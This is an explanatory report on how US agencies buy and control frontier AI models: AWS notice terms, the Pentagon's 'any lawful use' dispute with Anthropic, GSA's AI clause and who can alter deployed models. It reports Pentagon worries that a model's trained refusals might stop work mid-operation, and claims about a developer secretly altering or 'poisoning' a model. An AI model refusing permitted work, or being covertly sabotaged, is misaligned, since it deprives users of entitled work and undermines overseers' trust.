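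*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports the Pentagon's draft request for "minimal refusal rates". Both sides say the request is not in the final contract. OpenAI sells a lower refusal rate as a feature of its Cyber model, but it decides which customers may have it.

Approved customers in GovCloud may still be a model generation behind. On December 1, about a week after GPT-5.6 Cyber became available there, OpenAI announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, but it gave no separate date for GovCloud.

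### The agency's own choices

An agency's data largely determines which supply routes it can use, and each route has its own list of models. A civilian office with routine internal records can use OpenAI's own service at FedRAMP Moderate. A Pentagon office with controlled unclassified information needs a service approved at Impact Level 4 or above, such as Bedrock in GovCloud, and can use only the models approved there.

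Classified networks have offered even less choice. When Bedrock opened in AWS's Top Secret region, ExecutiveBiz's *Access Opens to Amazon Bedrock ML Platform on AWS Top Secret Cloud* (2025) named only Claude and an Amazon "embedding" model, which turns text into numbers for tasks such as search and cannot hold a conversation. Until early 2026, Anthropic's was the only AI system working in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Mint's *OpenAI signs pact to sell AI models to US defence agencies*.

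The Pentagon responded to its dispute with Anthropic by trying to widen its choice of models. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that engineers had started work on bringing several large language models into government-owned environments. He expected replacing Anthropic's products in operations in Iran to take more than a month. It was also unclear how quickly new models could be integrated into Palantir's Maven. Approving another developer therefore did not immediately give military users an alternative.

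#### Buying through the General Services Administration

GSA negotiates prices and terms for the whole government through its OneGov programme. Its first agreement with OpenAI, in August 2025, gave each participating federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a replacement that runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies get half off usage, with no platform fee or minimum order, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

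State, local and tribal governments, as well as federal agencies, can use the new agreement to buy from OpenAI directly, through resellers or through supported cloud marketplaces. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, OpenAI said that more than 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the wider offer could reach about 23 million people.

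A OneGov agreement makes a product easier and cheaper to buy, but it does not clear the product for an agency's data. OpenAI's OneGov discount applies to both its standard services and the FedRAMP-authorised versions, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*, so the buyer still has to choose the right version. The agreement does not replace the developer's approval either. OpenAI offers government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price, but only after verifying them.

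The place of purchase can also be misleading about who operates a service. Since November 2026, OpenAI has made it easier for companies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace. Customers who buy it there pay through AWS, but OpenAI operates the service, much as with Claude Platform on AWS.

GSA can also remove products. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA issued a directive to remove the company from its central AI platform. It reversed that decision after the California court granted a preliminary injunction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*. Anthropic's $1 agreement was due to expire on September 30, and FedScoop reported on September 10 that GSA had announced no plan to renew it. The same was true of Google's agreement for Gemini, so GSA was not necessarily penalizing Anthropic.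 Agencies could still look for another way to buy either product, but they could not count on the same price.

#### Selection for GenAI.mil

The Pentagon makes a further selection of models for its GenAI.mil portal. Most military staff and contractors probably don't have their own Bedrock accounts, so the models they can use for everyday work depend on what the Pentagon puts in the portal. In March, when the portal still offered little besides Gemini, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Google was also introducing Gemini agents to automate routine tasks across the workforce. He said the agents would start on unclassified networks and later move to classified ones.

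Security approval does not guarantee a place in the portal. OpenAI's models on Bedrock had held Impact Level 4 and 5 approval for two months by the time ChatGPT joined Gemini there. Claude had held the same approval for much longer but was never added.

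## What does notice before enablement give the developer?

Once AWS has listed an OpenAI model in a government region, it could switch the model on for an agency without OpenAI knowing. But according to ZDNet Korea, the companies' March 2026 agreement gives OpenAI notice before AWS activates a model for sensitive agencies, such as intelligence agencies. The notice gives OpenAI time to prepare, though nothing in the reporting suggests that OpenAI can veto the activation.

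There is little evidence for the term. ZDNet Korea covered it in half a sentence. PYMNTS's summary of The Information's report does not mention notice, and neither does CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*, which carried OpenAI's confirmation of the deal. Both were short business stories, so the omissions are weak evidence against the term.

The public does not know:

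- how long before enablement AWS must give notice
- which agencies count as sensitive (the CIA surely would, but the FBI does both intelligence work and ordinary policing)
- what AWS must tell OpenAI, which could be only the agency's name or also its plans for the model
- whether AWS owes a new notice when an agency adds a second model, or when a prime contractor gives an agency access through the contractor's own account
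- whether OpenAI can object, and what AWS must do if it does

It is also unclear how AWS would fit the notice into its usual procedure. If an agency's administrator can enable a model in the GovCloud console without waiting for anyone, AWS would have to hold the request until it had given notice. AWS has not published the equivalent procedure for its classified regions.

Notice matters more when the developer has no other way to learn of a new agency. On Bedrock, OpenAI could not find out by reading the agency's traffic.

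### Four possible rights

A developer could have any of four rights when a host wants to enable a model for a sensitive customer.

When notice comes after enablement, the customer can already use the model by the time the developer learns who the customer is. The developer can still ask for safeguards or complain, but it cannot affect the first days of use.

Notice before enablement gives the developer time to prepare. The developer can set up a classifier, assign staff or try to talk the agency out of a planned use. When the notice period ends, the host can switch on the model whether or not the developer is ready.

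A developer that has a right to object as well as notice can delay enablement, and perhaps stop it, depending on what the contract requires after an objection. The host might have to wait until the two companies agree, or only for a fixed time. If the host merely has to consider the objection, the developer gains little beyond notice.

Prior consent means the host cannot proceed until the developer agrees. A right to object differs mainly in that the customer gets access if the developer misses the deadline to object. Under prior consent, an overworked review team could block an agency without making a decision.

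OpenAI already has prior consent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the companies can evidently build a consent step when they want one. But requiring consent for every customer would be slow, and OpenAI wants to sell widely on Bedrock. In December 2026, it announced that its models had grown faster there than any other provider's.

The government can also require its own approval of customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. During that period, OpenAI's own approval of a customer was not enough. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

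### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence agency asks AWS for an OpenAI model on day 0. AWS tells OpenAI the same day and may enable the model N days later. OpenAI decides the agency needs an extra safeguard, perhaps a classifier for a particular kind of surveillance request, which takes S days to build and install.

Under notice alone, if the developer gets N days' notice and its safeguard takes S days to arrive, the agency can use the model without the safeguard for S − N days when S exceeds N. For example, if OpenAI gets 10 days' notice and the safeguard takes 30 days, AWS enables the model on day 10 and the agency can use it without the safeguard for 20 days. With 30 days' notice, there is no gap.

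For notice afterwards, suppose AWS enables the model on day 0 and tells OpenAI D = 5 days later. For the right to object, suppose an objection can delay enablement by up to P = 15 further days. If a formula gives a negative number, the gap is zero.

| OpenAI's right | When the agency gets the model | Formula for the gap | Days without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice afterwards | Day 0 | S + D | 35 |
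| Notice before | Day 10 | S − N | 20 |
| Notice with a right to object | Day 25 | S − N − P | 5 |
| Prior consent | Day 30, if OpenAI agrees | None | 0 |

Shrinking the gap makes the agency wait longer. In an emergency, an extra 20 days of waiting could do more harm than the missing safeguard would prevent. The model would also still have its ordinary protections during the gap, including its safety training.

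S is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards secure deployment would need, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. He expected to work them out with the Pentagon step by step. S could be several months if OpenAI has to do research before it can choose a safeguard, and two weeks' notice would then barely help. But if the right classifier already exists and someone only has to switch it on, S might be a day, and notice alone would protect OpenAI about as well as prior consent.

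OpenAI also reportedly has the right to require extra safeguards for particular deployments, which could change this result. If AWS must add a safeguard before it enables the model, OpenAI could respond to a notice by requiring one, which would work much like an objection that lasts until the safeguard is ready. If AWS only has to add the safeguard within a reasonable time, the 20-day gap remains. The press accounts are consistent with either version.

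### Telling a developer about a secret customer

The notice term reportedly covers the customers that AWS may be least free to name. If an agency has classified its use of a product, AWS cannot simply tell OpenAI about it. People generally need a security clearance and a need to know to receive classified information. The government would have to accept that someone at OpenAI needs to know, so it could limit what OpenAI learns regardless of what the two companies have agreed.

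OpenAI does have people who might be able to receive such a notice. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes cleared engineers who will work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers also involved. Those arrangements are for its Pentagon contract, and a clearance would not automatically entitle the same people to learn about a programme at an agency outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

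A cleared researcher at OpenAI who learned the customer's name could not repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who might include the engineers building the safeguard. Those engineers could work from a general request for a certain classifier by a certain date, provided the request revealed nothing secret. If OpenAI had a right to object, it would also need someone who was both cleared to read the notice and senior enough to use that right.

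AWS could avoid some of this by leaving details out. It might tell OpenAI only that an intelligence customer will get a certain model in the Top Secret region in ten days. OpenAI could then check that its standard safeguards work in that region, but it could not easily choose safeguards to suit the agency's plans.

Delays in passing on the details also use up the notice period. If a cleared person at OpenAI needs C days to get enough information to choose a safeguard, the gap under notice alone becomes S + C − N. With the numbers above, a week's delay increases the gap from 20 days to 27.

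### The NSA exclusion

On March 2, 2026, about two weeks before news of the AWS agreement, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use OpenAI's services. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications. OpenAI added that any services to those agencies "would require a new agreement".

OpenAI described the exclusion as a government assurance but did not publish contract text for it. In the same update, it quoted two new contract clauses about domestic surveillance of Americans, neither of which mentions the NSA. The assurance might be in another clause, in a letter or in something an official said. The Pentagon could abandon a spoken assurance much more easily than a contract clause.

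The exclusion is also limited to certain agencies and doesn't cover intelligence work in general. The contract language OpenAI published has a separate passage on "intelligence activities", which requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws when it handles private information. An intelligence officer in a regular military command might therefore be able to use the model for work that the NSA could not use it for.

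The exclusion and the notice term can both hold because they belong to different arrangements and cover different sets of customers. OpenAI's statement concerns only the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, while AWS agreed to sell OpenAI's products to other government customers too. OpenAI may get only notice from AWS before the CIA gains access, but the NSA, as a Pentagon agency, would first need a new agreement. If OpenAI has to sign that agreement, it effectively has a right of prior consent for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

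OpenAI did not say who the parties to a new agreement would be. Agencies that use Bedrock buy from AWS, so the NSA might argue that a new contract with AWS is enough. That reading would undercut the reassurance OpenAI was trying to give its critics, so it is probably wrong, but the published wording does not rule it out.

Notice could help OpenAI enforce the exclusion. Suppose AWS tells OpenAI it is about to enable a model for the NSA, and OpenAI has signed nothing. OpenAI could raise the exclusion before the NSA sends its first prompt, whereas without notice it might find out months later or never. Even a few days' warning would be useful, because OpenAI would not have to build anything to raise the exclusion.

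The Decoder reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the revised contract but argued that the public should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies. He wanted democratic processes to close the remaining gaps before intelligence agencies got access. Even prior consent would not meet his objection, because it would leave the decision with a company and not require anyone to tell Congress.

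### Notice owed to the agency

Agencies need notice too, because a developer or host may change or retire a model they depend on. The main federal guidance is memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage their money. Under the memo, agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, enhancements or components.

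An agency could consider asking for notice, decide against it and still follow the memo. Vought lists notice among the subjects that agencies "must" address in their contracts where applicable, and he cites section 3(g) of the memo as requiring it. But section 3(g) sets up a shared collection of purchasing advice. He may have meant the next section, on contractors' use of AI, but that section also leaves agencies to decide whether to require disclosure.

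The guidance on new versions is also optional. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one falls short. But he says contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor should not have access to the data that the agency uses for independent tests. An agency that tests quarterly could catch an unannounced change, but perhaps not until three months after the vendor made it.

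The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. It excludes intelligence agencies and AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system, so it does not cover classified military networks. AWS may therefore owe OpenAI notice about an intelligence agency, while OMB does not even recommend that the agency get notice of model changes. The agency can still negotiate for that notice.

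#### How much warning hosts give before retiring a model

Hosts' retirement policies give agencies more definite protection. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models that launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 stay available for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' notice of retirement. AWS followed this timetable for Claude 3 Haiku in GovCloud, starting the notice period on March 10, 2026 and removing the model on September 10. GPT-5.4, which AWS brought to GovCloud in June 2026, should stay available until at least spring 2027.

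Customers don't necessarily keep normal access for the full six months. The developer can raise the price for roughly the last three months, and a customer that does not use the model for 15 days, such as an agency that keeps it for occasional emergencies, may lose access early.

AWS has also given much less warning in some commercial regions, including some in Asia and Canada. Its schedule for several older Claude models there shows only 31 to 43 days between the start of the notice period and retirement. The policy contains no exception that would explain this. None of these regions is GovCloud, but an agency might still prefer the six months' notice in its own contract.

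For models launched since September 7, the notice period is either six months or 45 days, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Most models have six months, and each model's documentation states which period applies. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety and compliance, so OpenAI decides how much notice customers get even though AWS runs the model.

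In its 2025 policy, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least 30 days before upgrading a preview version. It emails the notice to people with certain roles on the customer's Azure subscription. If a prime contractor holds that subscription, the contractor gets the notice, so the agency needs a term in its own contract to ensure that it is notified too.

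If an agency gets 60 days' notice but needs 100 days to test a replacement, get it authorised and move its work, it has no working model for 40 days. The Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude more than six months after the president's order. Changing developers, as the Pentagon had to, is harder than moving to a newer version from the same developer, but 45 or 60 days still looks short for a classified system.

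Vought wants agencies to ensure that the components they need remain available for as long as necessary. On Bedrock, an agency that needs a model after its retirement date has to arrange this privately with the developer. Otherwise its requests fail, because AWS does not move customers to a newer model automatically.

These retirement policies cover the model, but AWS can change the surrounding service separately. In 2026, it twice revised how it handles flagged prompts. The policies also offer little protection when the government intervenes. O'Brien reported that when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, it also took Mythos 5 offline because the government had barred foreign nationals from using either model. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

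## Whose rules govern what an agency may do with the model?

When an agency uses a model, several sets of rules can apply to a single request. Suppose a military analyst uses Claude inside Palantir's software, on AWS's cloud, to look for patterns in phone records. Anthropic's usage policy may prohibit the request, while Palantir's contract with the Pentagon may allow it. AWS has its own terms for everyone who uses its cloud. The law and the Pentagon's regulations also apply to the analyst, regardless of what the companies have agreed.

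### How terms pass down

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it, so a developer's usage policy does not automatically bind the agency. The agency can accept the policy directly, much as a GovCloud administrator accepts the developer's licence before using a model. Otherwise, each company in the chain has to include the policy's limits in its contract with the next party. If Palantir left one of Anthropic's limits out of its contract with the Pentagon, Anthropic might have a claim against Palantir but none against the Pentagon.

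The government's terms pass in the opposite direction. The prime contractor signs the agency's terms and then has to get its own suppliers to accept some of them, which procurement lawyers call "flow-down". A company in the middle can therefore promise the agency one thing and the developer another. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a clause that GSA drafted in March 2026, the company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the government's terms, even though its only contract with the provider was a standard online agreement it could not negotiate.

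Contracts can settle such conflicts in advance by stating which document prevails. If they don't, the parties have to argue about it, and the agency may keep using the model in the meantime.

It also matters which version of a developer's policy applies. Anthropic's general policy prohibits using Claude to produce or design weapons, or to track people's location without their consent, including for battlefield management, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said that every use of Claude, including in government, had to comply with the company's usage policies. But Anthropic sought far fewer restrictions in its talks with the Pentagon. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance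 of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Hegseth made the Pentagon's position official on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

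Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in February that it was "not democratic" for one company to add its own rules to the laws Congress passes and the regulations agencies write under them. He wanted guardrails, but ones designed for military work. In his view, a company cannot sell AI to the War Department and then stop the department from doing its job.

Michael also thought a list of exceptions could never be complete. He told The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, that he could not foresee every use the military might find for AI over the next two decades. One exchange from the negotiations supports his point. In December 2025 he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's limit on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping to shoot down hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud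 deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives two accounts of what followed. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to accommodate missile defence. The Daily Wire also reports that Anthropic agreed to exceptions for hypersonic missiles and drone swarms. Even on Anthropic's account, the two sides had to negotiate an exception for a case the original limit did not cover.

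He also told Fortune (2026) that he feared a guardrail or a refusal might stop Claude working in the middle of a fight and put troops at risk, with no other model to replace it. The usage policy could not have stopped the model by itself, because it was only a contractual limit. But Anthropic's safety training could make the model refuse a request, and a contract allowing any lawful use does not change that training.

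In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted much of the Pentagon's argument. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the department was entitled to choose another supplier. He defended the two limits on different grounds.

On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently combining them took a lot of work. A capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. Buying the records is still legal, as it was before such models existed, but it now gives the government far more power.

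His argument on autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. This limit could therefore end as models improve, while the surveillance limit would last until Congress changed the law.

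Michael's appeal to democracy is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. Congress has passed many surveillance laws, though they leave the gap Amodei described. But no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in her July letter to Hegseth. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

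Michael told The Daily Wire that the department would follow its own internal policies. But in the January strategy, Hegseth told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that "any lawful use" wording shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If so, the strategy made the Pentagon responsible for managing that risk while also making its own checks easier to waive.

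Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because voters did not choose the company's two limits and cannot remove its chief executive. Another developer could impose worse limits for worse reasons, and the Pentagon would have the same complaint.

A supplier that declines to support a use is only setting the terms of its own product if the agency can buy from somebody else, but its terms work more like public policy if it is the only supplier. Anthropic was close to that position on classified networks in early 2026, which made Michael's complaint more reasonable than it would be now. The Pentagon has since signed up other companies, which has also reduced Anthropic's bargaining power. Warren cited a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

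### Google's agreement of April 2026

Google signed an agreement for classified work in late April 2026. Most of what the public knows about it comes from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) and many other articles repeated that account, so they do not independently confirm the terms.

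The broad permission is the best-supported term of Google's agreement with the Pentagon. The Information reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed that the agreement covered "all lawful use". Three days after the first reports, the Pentagon named Google among the companies that would provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

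The claim that Google has no veto comes only from The Information, but its report included what appears to be contract text. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The word "lawful" leaves Google free to object to an illegal decision, but Google would first have to learn about the decision and then show that it broke the law.

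Under the third reported term, which is the least certain, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. News outlets have paraphrased this term without quoting the contract, so it is unclear whether Google could refuse a particular change. If the report is accurate, this term matters more than the missing veto. A developer without a veto can still build a model that refuses certain requests, but it loses part of that protection if it must loosen its filters on request. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

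The contract addresses Anthropic's two concerns. In the passage PYMNTS quotes, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and the selection of their targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "must not", and the final phrase seems to qualify both uses, so the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance is acceptable if a human supervises it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational" and said it imposed no legal restrictions.

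Google did not confirm any of these terms. It said in a statement that it was proud to be one of several companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 Google employees had published a letter the day before the news broke, urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of work.

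### When the host has accepted broader terms

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. It used the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight and did not mention usage policies. It also said that American leadership depends on developers that enable the "full and effective use of their capabilities", which reads like a comment on Anthropic.

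AWS, Microsoft and Oracle are on the list in their own right, although customers mostly know them as hosts. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering "Oracle's advanced AI capabilities" for "lawful use". Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts had the same wording, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. The Pentagon has not published the contracts.

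A host's agreement could undermine a developer's limits, depending on what the host promised. If AWS promised only its own models and computing services, the agreement doesn't affect what an agency may do with another company's model on Bedrock. But AWS may have promised that the Pentagon can use everything on Bedrock for any lawful operation, including models whose developers prohibit some lawful uses.

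AWS generally can't give the Pentagon more rights in a developer's model than the developer gave AWS. Suppose a developer licenses a model to AWS on condition that nobody uses it for domestic surveillance, and AWS then offers the same model to the Pentagon for any lawful use. The developer's condition still applies, but AWS can't keep both promises. The developer's most direct claim is against AWS, which also distributes its model and may have invested in the company. The developer could seek damages, withhold its next model or ask AWS to cut off access. None of these would necessarily stop the Pentagon from using the model in the meantime, because AWS runs the model and the Pentagon has a signed contract allowing the use.

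In practice, a limit that exists only in the developer's contract with the host gives the developer some leverage over the host but very little over the agency. The developer is better protected if the agency has also accepted the limit, or if the host must get the agency's acceptance before enabling the model.

Microsoft's position could differ from AWS's because Microsoft has a long-term licence to OpenAI's models. If that licence lets Microsoft set its own terms for government customers, an agency might be allowed more uses through Azure than directly from OpenAI.

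### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA tried to settle the conflict for its own contracts with a standard clause. It removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, the main catalogue agencies buy from, on the day President Trump ordered them to stop using Claude, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. GSA published the first draft of the clause the following month.

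That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or any company supplying it. The clause would also have overridden all of those companies' terms and made the prime contractor responsible for the companies' compliance.

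One sentence in GSA's draft limited the ban on refusals by not requiring anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A contractor would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked surveillance requests, but could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training. The draft did not explain how to tell whether a trained refusal came from a "discretionary policy" or from something else, such as concern about accuracy.

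After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. It dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and limited the government's use of the model to the work defined in the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists three changes to the intellectual property terms since June, none of which restores the broader licence.

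The clause still prevails over any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including online terms that a buyer accepts with a click, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But with a narrower licence, fewer policies will conflict with the clause. For example, a developer's ban on mass surveillance doesn't interfere with an agency's order for a tool to summarise benefit claims, though it might interfere with an order for a tool to analyse bulk location data.

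#### Which companies the clause reaches

Each version assigned responsibility for the supply chain differently. GSA's March draft would have made the prime contractor responsible for every "service provider" in its supply chain. The June draft proposed separate duties for four roles: the developer, the operator that hosts the model, the integrator that adapts it and the provider that delivers the finished product. The final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the system. NVIDIA had argued for this approach, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

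This change could leave out developers whose models run on Bedrock. AWS handles the agency's prompts, so the duties apply to AWS, but a developer that never sees the prompts may not be handling government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) stresses that the prime contractor remains responsible even for a model it doesn't control. The contractor may depend on the developer for information that the clause doesn't require the developer to provide.

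That information matters because the clause requires some of the notice that OMB only recommends. The contractor must give the agency 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer or host decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days. It must also report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days. To meet these deadlines, a prime contractor will need similar promises from the developer in a separate agreement.

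#### Current status

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that applies before formal rulemaking, which is still to come and will include another round of public comments. GSA uses the clause in new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause covers GSA's own procurements but not contracts the Pentagon signs for itself, where Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction applies.

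Critics mostly welcomed the final version, partly because GSA had heavily cut back a separate requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the remaining language on accuracy and objectivity gave officials some room to pressure vendors. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

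### A disputed case: purchased location data

In a hypothetical case, a Pentagon counterintelligence office suspects that someone is watching a naval base. It buys a year of phone location records for the surrounding city from a data broker, without a warrant. It then asks a model to find the phones that pass the base unusually often and work out where their owners live, although nearly all the owners are Americans whom nobody suspects of anything.

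The case is difficult because both sides can argue that it supports them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence, but he also used purchased movement records as his example of what the law fails to prevent. In her letter, Warren asked the Pentagon whether it buys bulk location data and whether it uses AI to analyse that data.

The table assumes that buying and analysing the records is legal, as Amodei believes it is under current law.

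| Wording | May the office run the analysis? | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" | Yes | Whether the analysis really is lawful |
| Google's agreement, as reported | Probably, with human oversight | What counts as "appropriate" oversight |
| Anthropic's two exceptions | No, if this is mass domestic surveillance | Whether a search for one spy is "mass" surveillance |
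| Anthropic's general usage policy | No, because the phone owners have not consented | Whether the agency ever accepted the policy |
| GSA's March draft | Yes, and company policy could not justify a refusal | Whether a trained refusal would breach the contract |
| GSA's final clause | Only if the contract covers this kind of work | Whether a company's policy conflicts with the contract |

OpenAI's contract has its own clauses on domestic surveillance, so the broad permission for all lawful purposes would not settle the case there.

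NSPM-11 would not settle the question either. It bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban doesn't apply if the purchase is legal and a superior has approved the search. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum sets up no dedicated body to oversee the ban.

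"Any lawful use" is the clearest rule, but only because the Pentagon's lawyers decide what it allows, and they do so before anyone outside hears of the search. Anthropic's exception would be clear if the office asked for a profile of everyone in the city. If the search scanned everyone but reported on only forty people, the two sides would have to agree on what "mass" means, and Anthropic has not published a numerical threshold.

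## Who can change or switch off a model once an agency is using it?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic started with a claim that the company could control Claude remotely. On March 2, 2026, Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's "redlines". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memo was the only analysis the Pentagon relied on when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 17 Michael went further, declaring to the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

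WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* quotes a sworn declaration made on March 20 by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He said that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model. He added that Anthropic can provide an update only if the government and its cloud provider approve. He did not name the provider, which was AWS.

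Ramasamy works for Anthropic, the company he was defending, but the Pentagon had a strong reason to contradict him and filed no evidence that he was wrong. Its lawyers relied on his account of the Pentagon's testing when they asked the California court to rule for them. That account comes from a later declaration (docket entry 166-4), which covers events into April. In it, Ramasamy explains that a deployed Claude model is static, so it cannot drift. He adds that Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it completely.

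All this applies only to Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reached all customers because Anthropic runs its own commercial service and could ask AWS to cut off Bedrock. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit, limits the claim to classified systems "under existing arrangements". Another contract could give a developer more access.

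### How far the government retreated

Michael dropped the shutdown claim within a week. In his next declaration, dated March 24, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later told the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now cited the risk of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly alter a new version before delivering it.

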